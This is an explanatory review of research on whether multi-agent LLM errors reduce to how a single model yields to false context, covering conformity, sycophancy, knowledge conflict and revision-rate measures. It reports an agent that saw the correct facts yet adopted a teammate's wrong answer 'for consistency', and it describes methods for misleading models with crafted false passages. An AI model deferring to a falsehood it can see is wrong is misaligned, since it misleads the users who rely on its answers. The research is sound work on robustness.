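# Peer Messages as False Context: Whether Multi-Agent Errors Reduce to How One Language Model Handles Misinformation

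## The question and its terms

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model working on a task, usually with standing instructions and tools such as a search engine. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the work and pass their results to one another as text. Developers use these systems to write software, answer questions that take several steps, and have agents debate a problem before the system gives a final answer.

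An agent that makes a mistake can pass it to the next agent in a message, and the group can end on a wrong answer that some of its members would not have given alone. Single models have a weakness that looks similar. False text in the prompt can make a model wrongly answer a question that it answers correctly without that text. Is the multi-agent problem anything more than this single-model weakness?

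### One wrong answer, passed on

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents were asked which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. The first agent answered Wang. The second, a DeepSeek model, received the first agent's analysis in its prompt, along with the question and two reference passages. One passage described Wang as Hong Kong-born and American, and the other gave Richter's birthplace as New Britain, Connecticut. The second agent had answered Richter without the first agent's analysis, but after receiving it, the agent wrote out both birthplaces correctly, remarked that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and then answered Wang itself "for consistency".

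Gong and colleagues call this answer substitution. The message has to contain a wrong answer, the receiver has to be able to answer correctly without it, and the receiver has to end on that same wrong answer. The last condition matters because any extra text might cause an error, whereas in substitution the model adopts the specific error in the message. The first agent got the question wrong without having been told to mislead anyone.

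The second agent had the passages in its prompt, so the clash was between two pieces of supplied text, as Gong and colleagues point out about their own design. The argument needs a case without the passages, in which the second agent names Richter from its training alone whenever anyone asks. The message then contradicts what the model learned in training rather than other text in the prompt.

In that stripped form, the sentence that causes the error need not come from an agent. The user could have typed it, it could appear in the prompt without being attributed to anyone, or a search component could have supplied it. In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, a program searches an outside collection for passages close in meaning to the question and pastes them into the prompt before the model answers.

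| Source | What the second agent's prompt contains | Usual heading in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved document | A search result reads: "The director from the US is Wayne Wang." | Knowledge conflict |
| User | My own view: "The director from the US is Wayne Wang." | Sycophancy |
| Another agent | Another agent answered: "The director from the US is Wayne Wang." | Conformity |
| Nobody named | "The director from the US is Wayne Wang." | No settled name |

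These routes can overlap. *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated chatroom in which some agents store old conversations and search them later. A sentence that first entered the chat as an agent's message can therefore return as a retrieved document, with the same wording but a different label.

### Knowledge, context and conflict

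*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) defines parametric knowledge as what a model learns during pre-training, the first phase of training on general text. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training sets. Contextual knowledge is the information given to the model when it answers. The context is everything in the prompt: instructions, question, documents, earlier turns of the conversation and any messages from other agents.

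Researchers usually measure parametric knowledge by asking the question with nothing added, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) call the bare probe in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. A single correct reply may be luck, so *Task Matters* (2025) counts a fact as part of a model's belief only if the model gives the same answer under every rewording of the prompt and rejects the alternatives. This set is still a conservative lower bound, because sycophancy can affect the replies. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) put each multiple-choice question to a model seven times with the options reshuffled, and labelled it "known" if all seven answers were right. Ni uses the label to describe stability under this screening and does not claim that it shows knowledge. The second agent "knew" that Richter was the answer only in this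 limited sense.

A knowledge conflict occurs when text in the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this context-memory conflict, to distinguish it from intra-memory conflict, which arises when the training data contained contradictory versions of a fact. Two supplied texts can also contradict each other, as the message and the passages did in the original Wang and Richter case. Results from experiments on that kind of conflict do not necessarily apply to context-memory conflict, or vice versa, because a model with the right passage in its prompt can check the message against something other than its memory.

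### Who is speaking, and where

Chat models receive their prompt in blocks, each labelled with a message role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person's turns, "assistant" for the model's own earlier replies, and "tool" for the output of programs such as a search engine. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), for instance, uses a conversation with a system message, then a user message, an assistant reply, and a final user message that begins with the persuasive text. None of the four roles is meant for messages from another agent, so the developer of a multi-agent system has to choose which role to give them.

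Role is therefore different from source attribution, which is the wording in the prompt that identifies who makes a claim. For example, a block with the user role can contain the phrase "another agent answered".

A peer message is text in an agent's context that comes from another language-model agent, or that the prompt attributes to one. The definition includes attributed text because in many experiments researchers write the peer's messages in advance and run no second agent. Ju and colleagues represent each message by its content, source and time. In a debate, the receiver sees more than one such message. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), every agent receives the question, its own previous response and the previous responses of all the other agents in each round after the first.

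Sycophancy is deference to a user's belief, and conformity is deference to peers. Both words imply a human psychology that the experiments do not establish. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, say they use "conformity" only for a measurable pattern of revised answers, which is the safe way to read the term. Li and colleagues point out that one line of research set parametric knowledge against documents and another set it against users, but neither combined all three sources in one design.

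In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) list two main types of knowledge conflict from earlier research, in which a model's internal knowledge conflicts with either external evidence or context that the user provides. They add a further type, conflict between internal knowledge and evidence from other agents, which they study through experiments on conformity. This classification groups peer messages with false documents and mistaken users, but it leaves open how similar the three are. They also ask whether multi-agent systems "encounter issues that a single agent would not".

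The main measure in what follows is the harmful revision rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after someone inserts a text. If $a_0$ is the model's answer before the insertion, $a_1$ its answer afterwards and $t$ the correct answer, the rate is

$$P(a_1 \neq t \mid a_0 = t).$$

The beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. In the running example, the second agent's switch from Richter to Wang counts toward the harmful revision rate.

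### The reduction and its three readings

The sceptical position can now take the form of an argument.

1. A peer message reaches the receiver only as text in its context.
2. Single models give up correct answers when false text in their context contradicts them.
3. So an agent that gives up a correct answer after reading a peer message shows a weakness already familiar from single models, and the fragility of groups is nothing new.

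The first premise holds for any system whose agents communicate in text. (Batra and colleagues note that some experimental systems pass internal network states between agents instead, and the argument does not cover these.) A long record of research supports the second premise. The step to the conclusion, however, has two gaps. First, knowing that a message is "only context" doesn't settle how the model responds to it, because the words "another agent answered" are context too, and a model may have learned to weigh a sentence differently when it follows those words. Second, the conclusion extends a point about one agent reading one message to a whole group in discussion. The reduction becomes one of three claims, depending on how one fills these gaps.

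The *equal-response claim* is that the same false statement affects a model equally, whoever makes it. To test it, a researcher changes only the speaker and keeps the sentence, its position, its role and the number of repetitions fixed. A reliable difference in harmful revision rates between peer, user and document refutes the claim for that model. It helps to compare each rate with a no-source baseline, which is the harmful revision rate when the same false answer appears in the prompt with no named speaker. Hu and Qu introduced this control because ordinary conformity prompts both name a speaker and repeat an answer. The source increment is the rate with a named source minus this baseline. Under the equal-response claim, it should be the same for every source.

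The effect of the speaker is hard to isolate. Ni observes that the usual comparison of a system note with a user note also moves the claim from before the question to after the answer options, and that comparing an "expert" with a "peer" also changes the wording of the note. Any difference found this way might have nothing to do with the speaker. Averaging over many models can also hide a real effect, since one model's bias towards users may cancel out another's bias towards documents.

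The *shared-mechanism claim* holds that the same components inside the network respond to peers, users and documents. These components are often attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Suppose researchers switch off the heads through which a user's false claim changes the answer. If the user's claim loses its influence while the identical claim from a peer keeps all of its influence, the shared-mechanism claim is false. Finding that the network represents users and peers differently would not be enough to show this. As Batra and colleagues stress, a feature that researchers can read out of a network's activity may play no part in its decisions, so researchers have to test the claim by intervening on the network.

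The *predictable-group claim* is that a group's accuracy follows from single-model rates and exposure, and that discussion adds nothing. Exposure is the number or share of agents that read the false text directly. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison needed to test this claim. It compares a debate among three agents, some of which have read a false passage, with a majority vote over three independent samples from the same model, where the same number have been given the passage. The majority vote is the exposure-matched baseline.

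Some invented numbers show why the baseline is necessary. Take a question with two options, and let a model answer correctly with probability 0.9 on its own and 0.4 after reading the false passage. If one sample in three has read it, the majority is right when both uninformed samples are right, or when exactly one of them is and the misinformed sample happens to be right as well:

$$0.9^2 + 2(0.9)(0.1)(0.4) \approx 0.88.$$

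The vote scores almost as well as an uninformed model, although no agent has corrected another. With two misinformed samples the figure falls to about 0.59. A debate that scored 0.88 in the first case would look robust and would owe all of it to counting heads. (The sum assumes that the samples err independently and that all questions are equally hard. Real questions are not, which is a good reason to draw actual samples, as Becker and colleagues do, instead of multiplying averages.)

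If the debate result reliably differs from the baseline at the same exposure, the predictable-group claim is false, whether discussion corrects a misinformed group or misleads a well-informed one. A defender of the reduction could still reply that a debate is a chain of single handoffs, and that applying the right single-model rates round after round would predict the group's result. Testing this weaker thesis would require measuring how often a model yields to each kind of message it meets in the debate, including messages from agents that have just changed their answers.

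One of the three claims can hold while another fails. A source label might change the strength of a single shared mechanism, so that documents influence the model more than peers do. The equal-response claim would then fail while the shared-mechanism claim held. Hu and Qu suggest something close to this when they interpret an asserted answer as evidence whose weight depends on how the source is framed. Conversely, two separate mechanisms could happen to produce equal rates. Even if both claims held, predictions about the group could still fail, because a discussion contains things that a single false sentence does not, such as peers who argue for the right answer or several copies of one mistake that look like independent support. A group's accuracy could also match the baseline exactly while its members constantly changed their answers, if discussion corrected as many answers as it made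 wrong.

### Whether a fix carries over

The question matters in practice because it bears on whether remedies for false documents would also protect groups of agents. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, describes a calibrator that makes a system abstain when it detects conflicting evidence, and instructions that lead a model to identify a conflict and locate the passages responsible. Li and colleagues, whose framework does not include peer agents, fine-tuned (further trained) models on varied mixtures of user and document assertions so that they would better tell helpful claims from harmful ones.

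Suppose such training teaches the second agent to stick with Richter when it sees Wang in a search result. If the shared-mechanism claim is true, and the training works by changing that mechanism, the agent should also stick with Richter when it gets Wang from another agent. If only the equal-response claim is true, it may not, because two equally large weaknesses can need separate fixes. A developer would then have to include peer messages in the training data, or at least in the tests.

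Whether the predictable-group claim is true determines what those tests must include. If it is true, a developer can test each model alone, estimate how many agents will read something false, and predict from that how the group will behave. Otherwise, the developer must test the whole group, and a fix that works well on one agent may do little for three in discussion.

Some remedies for knowledge conflict have the opposite aim. The same survey lists one that adds training examples with substituted facts, so that a model relies less on what it has memorised. This suits a system whose documents are newer than its training, but in the running example it would presumably make the second agent readier to drop Richter. An agent that disregards every colleague would keep Richter but also refuse every correction, so a fair test of any fix has to report the beneficial revision rate along with the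 harmful one.

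## Single models facing context that contradicts their knowledge

The reduction's second premise is that single models give up correct answers when false text contradicts them. The evidence for this comes mostly from experiments with documents, and the early results conflicted. In 2021 researchers worried that language models ignored the passages in their prompts, but two years later others reported that models accepted almost any well-written falsehood. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers made the false passages and what else they put in the prompt.

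### Building a conflict

To test how a model handles context that contradicts its knowledge, a researcher records the model's unaided answer, asks the question again with a passage that supports a different answer, and counts how often the model gives each answer.

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its procedure with the question of who is chief scientist of Google DeepMind. The model answers "Demis Hassabis" and writes a background passage in support. The researchers replace Hassabis with Jeff Dean and have ChatGPT write a passage from scratch in which Dean holds the post. A separate program, trained to judge whether one text implies another, checks that each passage supports its answer. The researchers also show the model its own passage and discard the item if its answer changes, because this shows the original answer was not firm. Between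 0.7% and 16.6% of items failed this check, depending on the model and the question set. Finally, the model reads the passage about Dean and chooses between Hassabis, Dean and "uncertain".

The usual score is the memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c},$$

where $f_m$ is how often the model gives its original answer and $f_c$ how often it gives the passage's answer. A low ratio means that the model mostly follows the passage. This is not simply the harmful revision rate turned upside down, for two reasons. The ratio leaves out every reply that matches neither answer. Suppose that out of 100 correct answers a model keeps 20, changes 30 to the passage's answer and changes 50 to something else. Its memorization ratio is 40%, but its harmful revision rate is 80%. The ratio can also cover answers that were wrong to begin with. Xie and colleagues kept such items on purpose, and ChatGPT's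 unaided answers were wrong on 44% of their larger question set before filtering. Some of the switching they counted was therefore correction.

### Stubborn models and compliant ones

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, swapped names in passages to test how a model handles altered facts. They tested T5, a text-generating model they had trained further to answer questions from passages, and counted only questions it got right with the unaltered passage. One question asked whom the US fought in World War 1, and the original passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. When the researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", the model still answered Germany.

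The version trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, seldom gave the substituted answer more than half the time. It returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. Many of the remaining replies matched neither answer. Larger models favored the original answer more. On questions that had appeared in training, or whose answers had, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

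Longpre and colleagues regarded this as a fault, because a model that ignores its documents cannot give current answers when facts change. They also found that models trained with less relevant passages relied more on memory, presumably because those passages had been of little use. Adding name-swapped examples to the training data reduced the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

Xie and colleagues then tried both kinds of passage on the same eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models mostly kept their answers when names were swapped, as in 2021, but mostly gave them up when the passages were written from scratch. When two passages contradicted the model's answer and none supported it, the memorization ratio on the larger question set was between 1.7% and 15.8%. One swapped passage shows why swapping names had so little effect. It made London the capital of the USA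 but still placed the Washington Monument there, so most of the sentence still fit the old answer.

Models can accept a false fact swapped into an existing document, as well as false text written from scratch. Whether a swap succeeds seems to depend on whether the rest of the passage reveals it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) altered a single fact inside an existing document, and models often followed the altered version. Its 1,294 questions covered subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records, dates and place names. Changing a dose from 30 mg to 45 mg, for example, leaves nothing in the surrounding sentence that supports 30.

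Wu and colleagues also separated the cases in which only the model's own answer was right from those in which only the passage was right, so their results convert into the two revision rates:

| Model | Harmful revision rate | Share of correct answers replaced by the passage's wrong one | Share of wrong answers replaced by the passage's right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 41.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
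| Claude Sonnet | 56.4% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.2% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.3% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 79.2% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

The harmful rate here counts every answer except those the model kept. The paper's headline claim that models override their own correct knowledge over 60% of the time holds only for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Claude Opus gave up far fewer correct answers than GPT-4o and accepted corrections just as readily, so a model can resist false passages without losing the benefit of true ones.

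Some of this compliance comes from the standard prompt, which told the model to use the retrieved context to answer the question. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 to use its own judgment as well, it followed the passage less often, and the rate fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose. Developers of multi-agent systems also tell agents to build on a teammate's work, and an agent may defer to the teammate only because of that instruction.

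### When the false passage has company

Xie and colleagues varied how many passages supported or contradicted the model's own answer. GPT-4's memorization ratio was 8.9% with two contradicting passages and no supporting ones, 50.3% with two contradicting and one supporting, 65.4% with one of each, and 91.0% with one contradicting and two supporting. ChatGPT's ratio rose across the same conditions, from 3.7% to 30.0%, 43.0% and 86.2%. Xie and colleagues call this preference for passages that agree with the model confirmation bias, but a model that already had some grounds for its answer would also behave this way if it simply added up the evidence.

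Passage order can change the ratio. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second, so it strongly favoured the passage it read last. Order had little effect on GPT-4. A peer message placed after the documents could gain influence from its position alone, a confound of the kind Ni pointed out.

Wu and colleagues instead placed the one false document among four others on similar subjects, chosen by a search program. GPT-4o then adopted the false answer 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%, and Claude Opus did so 23.7% of the time, down from 28.7%. The extra documents also made Claude Opus less likely to adopt the right answer when the altered document contained it, with adoption falling from 90.1% to 77.8%.

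These results suggest that the two reference passages in the Wang and Richter example should have protected the second agent, since they supported the answer it already had, but they did not. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it is a reason to doubt that a peer message is just another passage in the context.

### Better lies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use false passages that language models write in bulk and sometimes refine. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of more than ten million true and false passages, built from 431,113 question-and-answer pairs. Some of the false passages contradict a fact outright. Others move it to a different time, or redescribe the subject so that the false statement seems to concern someone else with the same name. A language model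 then rewrote each one in six styles, including an encyclopedia entry, a blog and a news report.

On questions that the models had answered correctly without help, a single false passage brought every model's memorization ratio below 20%. The ratios were notably higher when the prompt also contained a correct passage. False passages in encyclopedic and scientific styles misled models more on questions about a single fact, while those written as news reports or in confident language misled them more on questions that required combining facts.

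Peng and colleagues also asked the models directly whether a passage was misinformation. GPT-4o recognised 91% of plain falsehoods about single facts when it knew the correct answer, and 88% when it did not. Llama-3-8B recognised only 19% even when it knew the answer, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which means it accepted nearly everything. A model that is good at identifying misinformation when asked may still be misled when it answers a question with the false passage in view.

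In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far the quality of evidence alone can change a model's beliefs by keeping false claims fixed and varying the support for them. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on genuine news articles, at three levels of difficulty. Easy claims openly contradicted the facts, while hard ones stayed close to the article but altered its logic or left out necessary context. GPT-4.1 then produced evidence for each claim in three roles: a planner that drafted it, a reviewer that looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a refiner that rewrote the draft to remove them. The models under test rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

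GPT-5 rated the hard claims 1.94 on average with no evidence. Evidence from an earlier generation method did not raise its average rating, which was 1.72. The average was 3.57 after one round of refinement and 3.91 after three. Across all models, belief in the false claims rose by 93.0% on average, and accuracy in the hard setting fell by 43.8% to 82.5%. These are relative drops, so a fall from 80% correct to 45% counts as a drop of about 44%.

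The effect of refinement is convincing because the claims stayed the same, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge conflicts. Wan and colleagues did not first establish that each model knew the truth, and a low initial rating may only mean that a claim sounded doubtful. If a model knew nothing about an event, believing a clever story about it did not mean abandoning a correct answer. The reviewer also removed whatever clashed with common knowledge, which gave the models fewer reasons to reject the claims.

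### How sure the model was

The more probability a model assigns to its own answer, the less likely it is to follow a passage that contradicts it. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence as the average probability of the words in the model's unaided answer, for models whose word probabilities are available. The relationship held in all six subject areas, with slopes from −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest slope, a rise of ten percentage points in confidence went with a fall of 4.5 points in the rate of following the passage. Even from no confidence to full confidence, the rate would fall by at most 45 points, so a highly confident model may still follow the passage.

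Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested the same relation with a user in place of a document. They asked seven models multiple-choice questions in medicine, economics and business, usually 100 times each, and measured how widely the answers spread:

$$H = -\sum_a \hat{p}(a)\log_2 \hat{p}(a),$$

where $\hat{p}(a)$ is the share of samples that chose option $a$. This quantity, the entropy, is 0 if every sample agrees and 1 if the samples split evenly between two options. The model then answered once more, the user suggested a new option that was always wrong, and the model could stay or switch.

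Averaged over the models, the switch rate on the four question sets was between 10.1% and 29.0% when the entropy was zero, and between 29.9% and 39.6% when it was higher. Llama 3.3 70B showed the largest difference, switching on economics questions 7.0% of the time when its samples had agreed and 77.2% when they had not. The switch rate of GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, rose from 13.9% to 29.9% on business questions but only from 16.6% to 18.1% on medical diagnosis. Uncertainty made no difference for Olmo 3.1 32B on business questions.

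Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to the training that uses human ratings to make models helpful, but their experiment does not establish that cause. They tested only models that had been through such training, and no condition presented the same wrong option without a user. Zero entropy also does not guarantee certainty, since an answer with a 1% chance would be absent from 100 samples about 37% of the time. The switch rate also counts switches from one wrong answer to another. The study does show that a raw switch rate mixes questions the model answered consistently with questions on which it was nearly guessing, and that the mixture differs from model to model.

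### Stable answers and their neighbours

A model that gives the same answer every time it is asked can still change that answer when given misleading context. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test on 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Adding misleading context lowered its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. In one item, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it changed its answer to Jacob Palis when several peers agreed on Palis.

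Xu and colleagues suspected that such facts were isolated, and that a model would hold on better to a fact if it also knew the facts around it. For each of 2,000 facts they therefore assembled about eight neighbour questions on things that the main fact presupposes, implies or relates to. Their score multiplies how often the model gets the main question right by the geometric mean of how often it gets the neighbours right:

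$$S = \hat{p}_{\text{target}} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m}.$$

A model scores 0.5 if it always gets the target right, gets one neighbour right 100% of the time, and gets the other right 25% of the time. The formula as written gives a score of zero if there is even one neighbour the model never gets right, however well it knows the rest.

They then kept only the questions the model had answered correctly in every sample, ranked them by this score, and tested the top and bottom groups under two kinds of pressure. In the peer setting, the model read a dialogue among other agents before answering. The agents either gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about the wrong person. (If the right answer is Newton, they might talk accurately about Leibniz.) In the source setting, the model read a passage attributed to a source of low credibility (friends and popular media),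 medium credibility (blogs) or high credibility (academic papers and well-known news outlets). The passage either attached the wrong name to the neighbour facts or gave true facts about the wrong person.

With a single piece of misleading material, accuracy fell from almost 100% to the following levels for the bottom and top 35% by neighbour score.

| Model | Peers, low score | Peers, high score | Sources, low score | Sources, high score |
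|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

Facts with well-known neighbours held up better by roughly 8 to 12 points in every model and under both kinds of pressure. A test that only repeats the question would have counted all these questions as equally "known". The losses are also far smaller than in the pilot, so its 33.8% should not be treated as typical.

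In most cells, accuracy was lower with peers than with sources, but the peer messages and false passages also differed in content. A dissenting peer gave the wrong name in reply to the question the model had to answer, whereas the false passage put the wrong name into neighbouring facts. The gap is therefore not evidence that models defer more to peers, so it does not count against the equal-response claim.

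In Xu and colleagues' more detailed tests on Qwen3, accuracy fell from 76% to 60% in the low-score group and from 90% to 80% in the high-score group as the number of opposing voices grew from one to ten. In a separate comparison of group line-ups, unanimous wrong peers reduced accuracy from 97% to 62% in the low-score group and from 98% to 81% in the high-score group. Accuracy was markedly higher in both groups when a single peer gave the right answer. More credible sources reduced accuracy more, again mostly in the low-score group. Across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the gap between the groups showed no clear trend.

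Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did not reliably protect its accuracy. Under source pressure, step-by-step reasoning reduced Qwen3's accuracy in the high-score group from 85.4% to 66.1%. Asking the model to reconsider in a second turn usually helped, and brought the same group to 90.2%, but it slightly lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy under source pressure. All these accuracies exclude refusals. The Thinking model declined to answer more often on low-score facts, so its share of correct answers among all replies was lower than its accuracy in the table.

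The last experiment bears on whether training a model to resist misleading documents would also protect it against misleading peers. Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had previously got wrong. After ordinary training on rephrased questions, it answered 92.4% of them correctly, but only 20.1% under peer pressure and 41.6% under source pressure. They then trained it further to give the same answers when related or irrelevant text preceded the question. This raised accuracy to 58.1% with misleading peers and 63.0% with misleading sources, while accuracy without pressure stayed about the same, at 93.0%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and 100 newly taught facts. The model may handle all sources through a single mechanism, or the further training may only have fixed the facts more firmly.

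### What to expect of peer messages

If peer messages affect a model the way other false context does, the harmful revision rate should fall as the agent's prior confidence rises. An agent that answers "Richter" in every sample should change to "Wang" less often than one that answers "Richter" in seven samples out of ten. It should change even less often if it can also correctly state where Richter was born and which films he made, though it should still change sometimes.

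Plausible errors should do more harm than absurd ones. Longpre and colleagues found that when they replaced a number or date in a passage with a name, on questions like those in training, T5 kept its original answer at least 83% of the time. Wu and colleagues altered names, for instance from Bob Green to Rob Greene, then to "Blob Lawnface", and models followed the passage less as the alteration grew. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 switched more readily to plausible suggestions than to random ones. A peer that names Wang, another real director and one of the two candidates, should therefore do more harm than one that names a fictional character.

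A message should also influence the second agent more if it includes a coherent invented biography than if it gives only a name, and less if its details support the other answer. Correct passages elsewhere in the prompt should weaken the influence of both kinds of message.

These predictions concern how yielding varies for a given speaker, so all of them could come true even if the equal-response claim is false. For example, the words "another agent answered" might add ten points to the harmful revision rate at every level of confidence, and the rate would still fall as confidence rose. In working groups of agents, copies of one model tend to have difficulty with the same questions, so a peer's genuine mistakes will probably cluster where the receiver is also unsure. The receiver would then yield often even without special deference to peers, so a fair comparison with documents has to use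 questions on which it was equally confident.

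## False statements with no named speaker

If six colleagues tell the second agent that the answer is Wang and it gives up Richter, either the six speakers or the six repetitions of "Wang" in its prompt could have caused the switch. Tests of peer pressure on language models usually vary the two together. They copy a design by the psychologist Solomon Asch, which Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) describe in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. Asch's subjects judged which of three lines matched a standard line after several confederates in the room had given the same wrong answer. With a language model, an experimenter can test the effect of repetition separately by removing the speakers from the prompt and keeping their answers.

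### Revision rates and their controls

Let $H_c$ be the harmful revision rate after an experimenter inserts some text $c$. With the same symbols as before for the first answer ($a_0$), the second answer ($a_1$) and the correct one ($t$), the beneficial revision rate is

$$B_c = P(a_1 = t \mid a_0 \neq t).$$

The two rates have different denominators. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, then gets 30 of those wrong and corrects 10 of the other 40. $H_c$ is 30/60, or 50%, $B_c$ is 10/40, or 25%, and the model's score falls from 60 to 40.

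Researchers need three controls for these rates. The first is a plain re-ask, since a model may change its answer merely because someone asks again. The second is filler that asserts nothing, since any extra text may also change the answer. The third is the no-source baseline, which researchers subtract from the rate with a named speaker to get the source increment.

$H_c$ counts every wrong answer, not only the one in the text, so it also helps to check which answers models switch to. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports this for 23 models, each facing four peers who all gave the same wrong answer. When models abandoned their answers on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, they switched to the peers' answer 83.6% of the time.

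### Six lines of text

Hu and Qu tested six models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. Their seven multiple-choice question sets covered science, academic subjects, common misconceptions and four kinds of reasoning puzzle. For each question, they computed the probability of each option letter and took the most probable as the model's answer. They chose the most probable wrong option as the false answer to promote. They then inserted six lines of text, asked the question again and determined the model's answer in the same way. The procedure involved no random sampling, so any change came from the added text. The harmful revision rates below cover 6,860 answers that were correct at first.

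| Text before the second reading | Harmful revision rate |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check the answer | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as "Please review the question carefully." | 19.7% |
| "The answer is X.", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| "Person 1: The answer is X.", and so on to Person 6 | 57.4% |
| "Alice: I'm fairly sure the answer is X.", and similar remarks from named peers | 66.8% |
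| A panel of expert professors: "Expert 1: The answer is X.", and so on | 79.4% |

The source increments are therefore −9.1 points for numbered people, +0.3 for named peers and +12.9 for experts. Under the equal-response claim, the increments should be equal, but those for numbered people and experts differ by 22 points, even though the false answer comes at the same place in each line. Most of the experts' increment came from the sentence introducing the panel. On questions where the model's initial confidence was below 0.9, the tag "Expert" alone added 1.9 points to the no-source rate, and the introduction added another 8.8. The named peers hedged ("fairly sure") while the unattributed lines did not, so the +0.3 may understate the named peers' effect.

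None of these speakers was another language model. The table cannot show what the words "another agent answered" would add.

The averages also combine opposite effects in different models. Numbered people raised the rate in Llama, from 68.6% to 77.8%, and in Gemma, from 42.0% to 48.5%. They lowered it in the other four models, most in the largest Qwen model, from 91.8% to 60.9%. The expert increment was positive in every model but ranged from 1.6 to 29.7 points.

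### How much needs no speaker

One way to divide the expert effect is to subtract the re-ask rate from both figures:

$$\frac{66.5 - 10.3}{79.4 - 10.3} = \frac{56.2}{69.1} \approx 0.81.$$

By this measure, about 81% of the expert panel's effect also occurred when the false statements had no named speaker. The figure is 78% with the neutral filler as the baseline.

With experts as the speaker, the models changed 79.4% of their correct answers, which is odds of 3.85. With no speaker the odds were 1.99, so the raw odds ratio is about 1.9. Hu and Qu report 2.40 from a mixed-effects model, a regression that lets the baseline odds of a changed answer differ by language model, question set and question. The raw ratio pools questions with very different baseline odds, which usually pulls an odds ratio towards 1, so the two figures are compatible.

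Other measures give the speaker a larger part. The average probability that moved onto the pushed answer was 0.21 with no speaker and 0.37 with experts. Corrected for the re-ask, the no-source share is then about 58%. (This average appears to include questions that the model had got wrong at first, where the pushed option was already its own answer.)

Even when all six lines gave the *correct* answer, the models abandoned 25.7% of their correct answers if the lines had no speaker and 15.7% if they came from experts. Some of the 66.5% may therefore reflect a general disturbance from odd-looking text, whatever it asserts. Subtracting the rates for correct lines leaves 40.8 points for the unattributed lines and 63.7 for the experts, so the unattributed effect is 64% of the expert effect. This calculation assumes that correct and incorrect lines disturb a model equally, which nobody has shown.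 On all these measures, more than half of the expert effect occurs without a named speaker, but 81% is the highest estimate.

### Other wordings and wrappers

Hu and Qu ran several variants to find out what makes the repeated answer work. Wording each of the six lines differently barely changed the rate, to 65.9%. Repeating a random wrong option instead of the most tempting one gave 60.7%. When the lines named an option that did not exist, such as E on a question with options A to D, the rate fell to 15.2%, between the rates for the re-ask and the filler.

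They also hid the options and let two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answer freely. Another language model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer. The no-source rate was 75.4%, only 26.5 points above the plain re-ask, so the re-ask alone must have changed about 49% of correct answers. In the multiple-choice test, the gap was 56.2 points over all six models. The effect therefore persists in free answers, but it is smaller than the raw 75.4% rate. The expert increment shrank to 2.1 points.

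Other variants presented the false answer outside a conversation. A "retrieved reference" produced harmful revision in 80.4% of cases, an unknown webpage in 74.8%, and a "corrupted log" in 67.7%. The log produced harmful revision about as often as the bare lines, even though the prompt described it as damaged.

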